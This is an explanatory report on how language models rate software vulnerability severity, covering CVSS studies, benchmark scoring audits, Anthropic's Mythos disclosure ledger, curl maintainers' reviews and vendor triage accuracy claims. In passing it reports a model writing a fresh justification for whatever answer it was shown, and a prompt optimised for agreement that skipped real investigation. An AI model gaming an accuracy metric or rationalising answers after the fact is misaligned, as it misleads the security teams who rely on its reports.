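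Models make errors on many of the same vulnerabilities partly because some descriptions contain too little information. Many of the shortest give only a product name and a type of weakness. Dixit and colleagues' language model got the severity level right for 62% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% of the longer half. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy, but they tested for a linear relationship, and such a test can miss an effect that levels off once a description is reasonably complete. Doubtful published scores would also lead models to make errors on the same vulnerabilities, because every model that interpreted the description sensibly would fail to match them.

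### What training on past scores adds

Dixit and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The model is small enough to train on a laptop chip in two and a half hours. Splitting the data by date matters because similar descriptions recur, and a random split can put near-copies of the test questions in the training set. Another system reportedly reached over 82% accuracy on severity levels, but its training data included CVEs from 2024.

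The table compares results on the same random sample of 2,000 test CVEs.

| Method | Correct severity level |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompt only, using the level it wrote | 20.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompt only, level computed from its vector | 43.5% |
| Always "medium" | 47.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 65.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini after training | 69.6% |

Before training, the model rated 62% of the flaws critical, compared with 13% in the NVD, and rated only nine of the 2,000 medium. The score it wrote matched its own vector in 3.4% of cases. Larger models make arithmetic mistakes too. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B both gave a vector a score of 9.8 when the correct score was 10.0. An evaluator can remove such errors by asking the model only for the vector and computing the score with the official formula.

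Training brought Phi-3.5-mini to 42% of the possible improvement over the "medium" baseline, but the word-based classifier was only about four points behind. Stock phrases therefore seem to contain much of the information that predicts an NVD label. The trained model still tended to rate flaws as more severe than the NVD did. On the full test set, it rated 7,568 flaws critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its critical ratings matched the NVD's.

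The model reproduced the whole vector for 48.8% of the flaws and got one metric wrong for another 25.5%, most often privileges required. In one such case, the description mentions both an "administrative service" and a "malicious user". The NVD's vector rates the privileges required as high, which gives a score of 7.2, but the model's vector rates them as "none", which gives 9.8. Dixit and colleagues concede that the model's answer is arguably reasonable, given the missing details.

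Other comparisons also favor trained models over prompted ones. For example, *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that versions of BERT, an older type of language model, beat GPT-4o mini on most CVSS metrics after training on labeled examples.

Prompted models may differ from published CVSS scores partly because they can understand an attack without knowing how raters score it. In *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 on 72 stored XSS flaws. Under FIRST's guidance, the scope of these flaws is "changed" because the malicious code sits on the server but runs in the visitor's browser. Without worked examples, the best of the three models got the scope right for 11 flaws. With similar examples in the prompt, the number rose to 59. An earlier system trained on past labels got all 72 right.

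In one of these cases, a model described the attack correctly but scored the scope as unchanged, on the grounds that the same authority manages both the server component and the web page. About 60% of the CVSS users in the survey by Wunder and colleagues made the same choice for XSS. When given the official answer, the model produced an argument for "changed" instead. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model's choice is right.

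### Why models overrate bug bounty reports

Bug bounty programs pay outside researchers to report flaws. The researchers' reports are much longer than CVE descriptions and usually include steps to reproduce the attack, so a model has more information for scoring the flaw. But the reward typically grows with severity, which gives them a reason to stress what an attacker might achieve.

Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform, each with a CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and several small models that a vendor could run on its own machines. They tested each model with up to four styles of prompt, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt.

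GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tied for the best score without further training, at 49.58%. Always answering "medium" would have scored 39.17%, so the two models achieved about 17% of the possible improvement over that baseline. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six points either way. Further training raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose its training settings using the test reports, so that figure is probably too high.

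Each combination scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports above their published scores. The low-severity reports are clearer evidence of an upward lean than the 45.4% figure, since a model with balanced errors would also score nearly half the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low. Each model also used the low rating too rarely, for at most ten reports.

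Feng and colleagues closely read the models' explanations for four reports and identified three causes of overrating. One was **treating possible harm as demonstrated harm**. For example, one report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and its author mentioned that an attacker could use it to plant login keys or a malicious script. The published vector lists no loss of confidentiality because the flaw itself discloses nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating rated the confidentiality loss "high", and DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files would let an attacker run code and then read data.

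Treating large harm as a change of scope is a misunderstanding of the CVSS rules. Scope depends on whether the damage crosses a security boundary, not on how severe it is. The CVSS 3.0 specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of the computer's system files. All eight models answered that the scope was "changed", but it is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same authority.

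The models may have chosen "low" so rarely because they **treated missing facts as the worst case**. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating, but a low rating requires ruling out anything worse, and reports seldom contain enough information to do that. The models often described a report as incomplete and then rated the flaw more severely. This is the most debatable of the three causes. Feng and colleagues hold that raters should treat missing information as unknown, but FIRST tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case, a rule the models may be applying too broadly.

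The researchers didn't count how often each cause occurred across the 240 reports. The causes fit the overall pattern of errors, but four reports are too few to show how much each contributes.

### Models also overrate urgency

Models also tend to err on the high side when they choose a response instead of a CVSS score. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 vulnerabilities with SSVC, a decision-tree alternative to CVSS. The models judged whether attackers were exploiting each flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it would do and how much it would harm the organization's mission or people's wellbeing. A program then followed the decision tree to one of four outcomes, from "track" (keep watching) to "act" (fix immediately).

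For a high-stakes organization such as a power plant, kappa between the models' outcomes and the reference outcomes was only 0.06 to 0.10. Most reference outcomes were "track", which tends to lower kappa, but each model also chose a too-urgent outcome more often than a too-relaxed one. Only Gemini got more outcomes right than wrong, with about 22,200 of 41,472 correct across all prompts and repeated runs.

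Al Haddad and colleagues took most of the answers underlying the reference outcomes from CISA's public records. Those records don't cover mission and wellbeing, which depend on the organization, so the researchers invented a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure center and assigned them high, medium and low stakes themselves. The models did worst on the mission and wellbeing question, perhaps because the invented settings gave them little information.

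### Results from newer models

The large-scale tests by Feng and colleagues and by Al Haddad and colleagues used only old models, so they can't show how often a current model overrates flaws. Feng and colleagues argue that accuracy didn't rise with capability among their eight models, but that is a weak basis for predicting how well much stronger models would do. They also tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. Opus could run code and consult the CVSS specification, while Haiku had no tools, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

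Opus made no arithmetic errors. A current frontier model also answered the Word question correctly, although it may have remembered the example from the specification. Opus still extended the attack beyond what was reported. One report described a website that lets users change their account's email address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1.

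The researchers then had a model rewrite each report in a fixed format that separated what the attacker gains, what the test attack showed and what the reporter claims, and that listed the missing facts. Opus lowered its score for the email flaw to 4.2. The format's wording also affected the score, which fell to 2.4 when an earlier version stated outright that the reporter hadn't claimed a takeover. The format could also make a model too cautious. For the file-overwriting flaw, Haiku counted little more than the file the test had created and scored it 4.0.

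When the prompt allowed "undetermined" as an answer, both models gave it for attack vector and privileges required on all three reports about software libraries. That answer seems more accurate than a confident guess because a library's exposure depends on the program that uses it, but a benchmark that requires a single CVSS vector gives no credit for "undetermined".

Each of the four reports had a label from Huntr and another from the NVD, and on three of them the labels conflicted.

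| Flaw | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 9.3, critical | 8.8, high |
| Code injection | 9.4, critical | 9.8, critical |
| Email change without a password | 8.1, high | 3.5, low |

Huntr's label for the email flaw includes the account takeover, and the NVD's doesn't. Opus's original score of 6.1 is therefore too low by Huntr's label and too high by the NVD's, and its severity level, medium, matches neither.

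In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited security benchmarks using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the benchmarks, CTIBench and the newer AthenaBench, require models to produce CVSS vectors, but they ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.29 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

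Some of the difference comes from how the scoring scripts extract an answer. CTIBench's script takes the last vector anywhere in the response, while AthenaBench's checks only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTIBench responses. The rules gave different results for 46% of the responses from GPT-OSS, an open model, but for none of GPT-5.4's and 0.1% of Sonnet's.

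AthenaBench's script also leaves out responses in which it can't find a vector. When the researchers counted these as maximally wrong, nine models' scores fell by a median of 56 points. A published benchmark score may therefore reflect formatting as much as judgment, and old and new models can be meaningfully compared only if the same script graded both.

### Giving the model more evidence

If short descriptions cause many of the errors, more information should help. Pan and colleagues built a system called EAVA to test this on bug reports from open-source projects on GitHub. One report describes folder permissions changing when files synchronize, but doesn't make clear whether the attack vector is local, adjacent or network. According to the project's homepage, the program is a client for cloud storage, which suggests "network".

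EAVA uses separate models to summarize a report's code, screenshots and project information. It passes the summaries to a small model trained to give a CVSS value with supporting evidence. To create the training material, the researchers showed a larger model the NVD's answer and asked it to explain how the report led to that answer. They then rewarded the small model for choosing values close to the NVD's.

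The training and test data came from 6,446 reports, split by date. The results below are F1 scores for the severity level, averaged across levels and weighted by how common each level is.

| System | Severity F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted with examples | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted with examples | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted with examples | 0.572 |
| Best earlier trained system | 0.587 |
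| EAVA with a larger, untrained model that looks up past cases | 0.584 |
| EAVA without code summaries | 0.634 |
| EAVA without project information | 0.646 |
| EAVA without screenshots | 0.658 |
| Full EAVA | 0.672 |

Each kind of extra information helped a little, and training helped more. Some of the gain from training may come from better judgment, but some surely comes from familiarity with how the NVD assigns values. The evidence EAVA presents isn't an independent check on those values, because EAVA learned from explanations written to justify them.

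### When a model and a label disagree

Pan and colleagues also asked eight security practitioners to review EAVA's ratings of 40 flaws, or 320 metric choices. EAVA differed from the NVD on 36 of the choices. The practitioners chose the NVD's value in 12 of these cases and a different one in 24. In 18 of the 24, the researchers concluded that the public information wasn't enough to determine the value or that the NVD's choice might be wrong. For one flaw in unpacking ZIP files, the NVD rated the loss of availability as high, though the report mentions no such effect. EAVA and the commercial database Snyk both rated it "none".

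So up to half of the 36 mismatches may not have been clear errors by the model. But the practitioners saw EAVA's answer and reasoning before they chose, so anchoring may have affected their choices.

Berriche and colleagues examined a much larger set of mismatches. They searched all eight benchmarks for questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the label. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative sources, then checked 998 of these questions. It found the label correct in 65% of cases and wrong in 24%, and most of the rest were uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 sampled decisions. The models were therefore wrong more often than the label, even when many of them agreed. The questions cover many security topics, so the rate for CVSS labels alone could differ.

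One doubtful label is CTIBench's reference vector for CVE-2021-42141, which lists a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 9.8. The CVE's description mentions only a possible denial of service, and CISA's vector lists only the loss of availability, for a score of 7.5. Most of the models chose CISA's vector, and the benchmark marked them wrong.

A consistent pattern of mismatches over many flaws is stronger evidence than a single mismatch, which shows only that two ratings differ. When an untrained model rates 62% of flaws critical and the NVD rates 13% critical, scattered labeling mistakes can't explain the gap. The pattern still can't show which ratings track real harm, because the labels may follow a convention among raters.

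The evaluator can learn more from one case by finding the metric on which the two vectors differ. For the flaw in the "administrative service", that metric is privileges required, and someone with a copy of the software could test whether the attack works without an administrator's account. Testing wouldn't settle the score for the email flaw, because people can agree that the site skips the password check and still disagree about whether the score should include the account takeover that might follow.

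## What did expert agreement with Claude's severity ratings show in 2026?

Security firms working for Anthropic gave the same severity level as Claude for nearly nine in ten findings in two published samples, from April and November. Results from May imply that agreement was at most 69% on real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. Maintainers agreed with Claude less often than the firms did in November, and the maintainers of the program curl accepted only four of 45 ratings from Anthropic's scanner. The agreement rate depends heavily on which findings each sample includes, and the November sample seems to leave out most of the findings that reviewers had downgraded by May.

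### The April figure

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. More than 99% of its findings were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported how often expert contractors agreed with Claude's severity ratings. The contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand. Their ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That is about 176 exact matches, 18 reports that differed by one level and four that differed by at least two.

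From this, Carlini and colleagues projected that Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws, and thousands more high-severity ones, if the rest of its findings held up equally well. They acknowledged that they couldn't be certain of the severity levels. They also wrote that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its rule that a human checks every report, and high agreement would make that easier to justify.

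If the 198 reports were independent, the 95% interval around 89% would run from about 84% to 93%. The mix of severity levels creates much more uncertainty than the sample size. If Claude and the contractors each used the four levels equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.85. If each rated 90% of the flaws high and 10% critical, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.39. The second mix can't be exactly right, because high and critical are adjacent and a few ratings differed by more than one level.

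Low severity ratings were probably rare among the 198 reports because of how Anthropic selected them. One copy of Mythos searched a program and reported any flaw it found. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was "real and interesting", which removed valid but minor ones. Anthropic triaged the rest and sent the most severe to the contractors.

Anthropic did not publish the table comparing Claude's severity levels with the contractors'. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell whether the mismatches were mostly on "critical" ratings, which would undermine the projection of a thousand critical flaws. Anthropic also didn't report how often two contractors agreed with each other, or whether they saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

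Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the 89% agreement figure impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't said how often Mythos flagged correct code. Other researchers had found that models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in correct code. A model could therefore rate the severity of every real flaw correctly and still send maintainers many false reports.

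### What reviewers had found by May

Six weeks later, Anthropic gave a figure for false reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its program to let about 50 partners search their own software with Mythos. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Nearly all of these reviewers worked for six outside firms that Anthropic used, and Anthropic's staff handled a few cases.

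| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, medium or low | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The update doesn't report how often reviewers chose exactly the same rating as Claude, but these figures set an upper limit. Claude had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical, so any reviewer who chose medium or low disagreed with it. Exact agreement was therefore at most 62.4% overall, and at most 69% (1,094 of 1,587) among the real flaws. It was lower if reviewers changed any "critical" ratings to "high" or the reverse. The share of ratings within one level of Claude's may have been much higher.

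Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. April's 89% would have given about 5,500. Even the lower projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings would be confirmed as high or critical at the same rate as the reviewed ones. If the firms started with the most convincing reports, the final number would be lower.

The drop from 89% to at most 69% is hard to explain. Chance is unlikely to be the cause, because the margin of error on the May figure is only about two points if the findings are independent.

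A different mix of severity levels would have to be extreme to explain the 89% overall agreement in April. Even if the contractors agreed with every medium or low rating from Claude, and with 69% of its high and critical ratings, nearly two-thirds of the April reports would need to have been medium or low. That doesn't fit Anthropic's statement that it sent the most severe bugs for review.

The April reports may have been easier to rate in other ways. Many of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, a type their team knew well, while the May findings came from a much wider search. The reviewers may also have become stricter, or seen Claude's ratings in one period but not the other. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right.

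### How the public ledger works

Anthropic published a ledger of its findings with the May update, listing the ratings from Claude, the firms and the maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Claude's rating comes from its first analysis, before any outside review, and that the maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory. Many findings lack one or both of the human ratings.

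The ledger also lets outsiders check that Anthropic hasn't changed a record. While a flaw is secret, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details that can't be used to work them out. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the hash, which will match only if the details are the same. If a firm later revises its rating, the finding's page shows both versions.

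The hashed details include both Claude's rating and the firm's. When a hash covers the firm's rating, Anthropic must have calculated it after the firm's review, so it can't prove that Claude rated the flaw first. The reader has to trust Anthropic on that. The ledger also doesn't record whether the firm had seen Claude's rating.

By 2 November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after the firms' review and another 3,225, about 63% of all reports, without it, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and the findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub security advisories, for a total of 733 identifiers.

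Three of the November totals were lower than in October, mainly because Anthropic had found that many reported findings were duplicates. The May projection may therefore have counted some flaws more than once.

### Claude and the firms in November

The November dashboard has the full table that was missing in April. It covers 1,868 ledger findings that an outside firm had reviewed.

| Claude's level | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
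|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| **Total** | **189** | **1,222** | **402** | **55** | **1,868** |

Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' exactly 88.0% of the time and were within one level 97.9% of the time, almost the same as in April. Kappa was 0.78. A program that always answered "high" would have matched the firms 65% of the time, so Claude achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over that baseline.

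Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, is slightly lower than ordinary kappa, at 0.77 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, because a few disagreements were very large. Claude rated 14 flaws critical that the firms rated low, and rated three low that the firms rated critical. The figure of 97.9% within one level doesn't show how large the remaining disagreements were.

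Claude's "critical" ratings were much less reliable than its "high" ratings. The firms agreed with 96% of the "high" ratings but only 56% of the "critical" ones, and they lowered most of the other "critical" ratings to "high". Claude rated 302 findings critical and the firms rated 189 critical, so using Claude's ratings to estimate the number of critical flaws would have given a figure 60% too high in this sample. This matters for the April projection, which included more than a thousand critical flaws.

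Of the 189 flaws that the firms rated critical, Claude rated 170 critical and another 14 high. A company that treated Claude's "high" and "critical" ratings alike would have missed only five. But if it called in staff at night for every "critical" rating, nearly half of the calls would have been for flaws that the firms rated lower.

Overall, Claude's rating was above the firm's in 9% of cases and below it in 3%. On average, Claude rated flaws 0.08 levels higher. Anthropic attributes the firms' lower ratings to project-specific rules that the firms take into account but Claude can't see when it rates a flaw. If so, some of the disagreement comes from missing information, and Anthropic could test this by giving Claude the rules and having it rate the same flaws again.

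### Missing disagreements

The November table covers fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed, and the ones it covers aren't a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes reporting critical and high flaws, and the ledger shows a finding's severity ratings only after Anthropic has sent the report. A finding that Claude rated high and a firm reduced to medium may therefore take longer to appear than one that both rated high.

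This seems to have a large effect. By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 of Claude's high or critical findings to medium or low. The November table contains only 57 such downgrades, even though the firms had reviewed thousands more findings by then. At least 436 of the earlier downgrades are therefore missing from the table or have changed. Some may have been duplicates or reviews by Anthropic's own staff, and the firms may have revised others. But the simplest explanation for most of them is that Anthropic hadn't yet reported those flaws.

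This selection is more likely to leave out flaws that Claude overrated than flaws it underrated. A flaw that the firm raises from Claude's medium to high moves up the reporting queue and is more likely to reach the table, while one it lowers from high to medium moves down. The true average difference is therefore probably larger than +0.08 levels.

Anthropic could settle this by publishing the same table for every finding the firms have reviewed. It wouldn't have to identify any software, since the table contains only 16 counts.

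### Maintainers gave lower ratings

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings after the ledger's late-August update. Among the findings that had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. Claude therefore rated at least 40% of these findings high or critical when the maintainer rated them lower, so the two ratings could have matched exactly on at most about 60%.

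The results are easier to compare if each is expressed as the share of flaws Claude rated high or critical that the other party also rated high or critical.

| Who checked Claude's rating | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Reviewers, May, all findings | 62.4% |
| Reviewers, May, real flaws only | 69% |
| Maintainers, after the August update | At most 56% |
| Outside firms, November ledger | 96% |

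The maintainers' result is much closer to the May reviewers' result than to the firms' in November. This is evidence against the idea that the firms rate flaws much as maintainers would, but it doesn't disprove that idea. Maintainers usually give their ratings in published advisories, so Garrity's sample leaves out most flaws that they hadn't yet fixed. Maintainers may also favor mild ratings for their own software. Even if they rate honestly, their standards differ, as Anthropic points out, so one project may rate a flaw "critical" that another would rate "low".

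Anthropic's table compares Claude's ratings only with the firms', and Garrity's figures compare them only with the maintainers'. Comparing all three on the same findings would be more informative. If the firms and maintainers usually agreed on lower ratings than Claude's, that would be fairly strong evidence that Claude overrates severity. If the firms usually agreed with Claude instead, the maintainers might be too lenient, or the firms might be missing the same facts as Claude.

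### Ratings without vectors

In an earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity objected that the ledger gives up to three severity levels but no CVSS vectors. The reader can see that Claude rated a vulnerability "critical" and a firm rated it "high", but not whether they disagreed about the access an attacker needs, the damage or something else. The raters may have used different methods. Anthropic's glossary defines severity only as "the assessor's rating of impact" and doesn't mention CVSS.

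The titles of a few findings do include a CVSS score, such as 9.1 for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost and 9.8 for one in the chat software Rocket.Chat. So someone calculated scores for at least some findings, and Anthropic may have more vectors than it has published. It has some reason to keep a flaw's vector private, like the type of bug, while the flaw is secret, but that reason no longer applies once it reveals the flaw.

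Even a partial release would help. The 110 findings that Claude rated critical and the firms rated high make up about half of the disagreements in the November table. If most of them differed on privileges required, for example, Anthropic would know to give Claude better information about user accounts. If the vectors were the same, Claude and the firms would have to be using different rules to turn a vector into a severity level. Garrity suspects that Claude is working from a generic prompt and might do much better with one written by an expert on severity. This is plausible but hasn't been tested on these findings.

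The ledger also has only one rating from Claude for each finding. In *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, Tenable reports that the model ranked severity differently when given the same prompt on different runs. Claude's recorded ratings may therefore be partly due to chance, as a human expert's can be. Repeating each rating a few times would show how much of the disagreement with the firms comes from this instability.

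### Five findings in curl

Curl's maintainers have described their reviews in more detail than the ledger does. Curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, received a report from Mythos on 6 May 2026. Someone else with access to the model had run the scan for him.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations covered in curl's documentation. Missing project knowledge may explain these mistakes, although that knowledge was public.

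Stenberg doesn't give Mythos's severity ratings for the five findings, so the case is mainly evidence about whether the flaws were real. Even counting the ordinary bug as real, two out of five is well below the 90.6% in Anthropic's May figures. But five is a small sample, and curl is an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were gone. Mythos also described about 20 bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

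### Forty-five findings in curl

In November, curl's maintainers reviewed a larger batch, this time with severity ratings. They had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November, it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which Claude model the service uses. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdicts:

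- The maintainers accepted five findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. One of these was the finding the scanner had rated medium.
- They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong. The suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it was meant to remove.

To calculate agreement, "none" has to count as a severity level for the 40 findings that the maintainers rejected as vulnerabilities.

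| Scanner's level | Maintainers: medium | Maintainers: low | Maintainers: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 4 | 40 |

The scanner's severity ratings matched the maintainers' on four of the 45 findings, or 9%, but all 45 were within one level. Reporting only the second figure would make the result look perfect. On this scale, the patch that would have created a vulnerability counts as just one level off.

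Leaving out the findings that the maintainers rated "none" changes the result just as much. Five findings remain, and the scanner's ratings matched the maintainers' on four of them, for 80% agreement. Anthropic's November table has no column for "none", so it can't show this kind of disagreement. A finding that a firm rejects altogether would lower the share of valid findings but not the severity agreement.

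The 9% depends partly on which findings the scanner classed as vulnerabilities. It also reported 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't analyzed when Stenberg wrote. If they agreed with all 23, the scanner would have been right about 27 of 68 findings, or 40%, which is the highest possible rate for the whole batch.

The curl project was also gradually raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, and it now rates more of the flaws that seem very unlikely to cause harm as "none". Stenberg describes AI-generated reports that combine options in ways no real application would. A formal vulnerability record for such a flaw protects no one and creates work for everyone who uses curl. The maintainers were also overloaded with reports, so they had a practical reason to be stricter.

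It isn't clear how many of the 40 would have passed the old threshold. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. At the earlier rate, 19 of the 45 would have been ordinary bugs instead of 36. If the other 17 had all counted as low, the scanner would have matched the maintainers on 21 findings, still only 47%. This adjustment is generous because it attributes the entire difference to the new threshold.

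The change makes it harder to compare models over time. A newer model could rate the same flaws the same way as an older one and score worse because curl had become stricter. Stenberg also says curl has given up on CVSS and relies on the security team's combined knowledge, so evaluators have no CVSS vector to show which of the team's judgments have changed. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator would have to ask the maintainers to review both sets of findings under the same threshold.

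The batch is also a poor guide to how the scanner handles serious flaws. An Anthropic researcher had earlier used the scanner to find a memory error in curl that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The maintainers called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. They rated it high severity rather than critical because an attack would need, among other things, an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, and would most likely just crash the program.

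## Does agreement mean more when the verdict is yes or no?

A yes-or-no verdict is easier to check against facts than a severity rating, but its agreement rate is also easier to inflate. If a researcher attacks a test network, the resulting alert comes from a real attack, whatever an analyst thinks of it, but no such test can settle whether a flaw is "high" or "critical". However, when nearly all cases have the same yes-or-no answer, a system can agree with a perfect analyst almost every time by always giving that answer.

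### Three systems with 99% agreement

Suppose monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts, and 100 of them are attacks. A system that always answers "benign" would agree with a perfect analyst 99% of the time while missing all of the attacks.

Two other figures expose this. Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless alerts that it clears. Agreement is a mixture of the two:

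Agreement = share of attacks × sensitivity + share of harmless alerts × specificity

With so few attacks, sensitivity hardly affects the result.

| | Always "benign" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| **Agreement** | **99%** | **99%** | **99%** |

System B raises 80 more false alarms than System A and catches 80 more attacks. Most companies would accept that trade. Cohen's kappa does separate the three systems, at 0, 0.16 and 0.64, but it has the prevalence problem and doesn't show how many attacks each system missed.

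### What CrowdStrike and Semgrep claim

CrowdStrike sells software that watches company computers for intrusions. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its Charlotte AI sorts real threats from false alarms with "over 98% accuracy". Semgrep sells a code scanner, and its AI Assistant judges which of the scanner's warnings are real problems. Semgrep's *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) reports 96% agreement with the company's researchers, and its *Announcing an AI AppSec engineer that users agree with* reports 95% agreement with users. Later that year, Li and Jayaram (2025), in *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers*, reported over 96% agreement from users who audited the Assistant's decisions.

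| Claim | Sample | Share of real threats or flaws | Who supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, over 98% | Not stated | Not stated | Its own analyst team |
| Semgrep, 96% | Over 2,000 findings | Not stated | Its own researchers |
| Semgrep, 95% | Over 250,000 findings, 45 or more companies | Not stated | Customers |
| Li and Jayaram, over 96% | Not stated | Not stated | Customers who audited decisions |

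CrowdStrike's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the alerts were real threats. A score of 98% would be impressive if half of them were, but always answering "benign" would score the same if only 2% were. CrowdStrike also trained the model on past decisions by the team that the labeling analysts belong to, so the figure partly measures how well the model imitates that team.

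A later paper from the company, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, is much more informative. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on analysts' verdicts and tested it on 42,686 alerts from a later week. The model was right 82.6% of the time. This wasn't a test of the 2025 product, so it doesn't refute the 98% figure.

They also tested general-purpose models on 1,000 of the alerts, about 61% of which were malicious, judging from the published rates. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 47.0% of the malicious alerts and cleared 97.2% of the benign ones, so it agreed with the analysts on 66.6% of alerts overall. At those rates, in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks, it would agree with the analysts 96.7% of the time and still miss more than half of the attacks. Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model and had no training for this task, but the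 same arithmetic applies to any model.

Khanna and colleagues also set a threshold for closing alerts automatically. Analysts were comfortable with this if 98% of the closed alerts were benign, and the trained model met that target on the data used to set the threshold. In the test week, the benign share fell to 90.8%, so about one closed alert in eleven was a real threat. If 61% of the whole test set was malicious, that is roughly 1,100 threats.

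Optimizing for agreement alone can also produce a model that hardly investigates. The researchers used software to search for the most accurate prompt, and it found one that scored about 87.5% by applying fixed cut-offs, such as calling a program benign if it was common enough. They rejected that prompt as brittle and useless to analysts, although one that required broader reasoning scored 72.0%.

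The 96% agreement rate in the title of Semgrep's post covers only the findings that its researchers considered real, so a program that called every finding real would score 100%. Assistant agreed with the researchers on 41% of the findings they considered false. An early version had agreed on 91% of the real findings, 25% of the false ones and about 55% overall, which implies that roughly 45% of the findings were real. With that mix, the improved version would agree on about 66% of findings overall.

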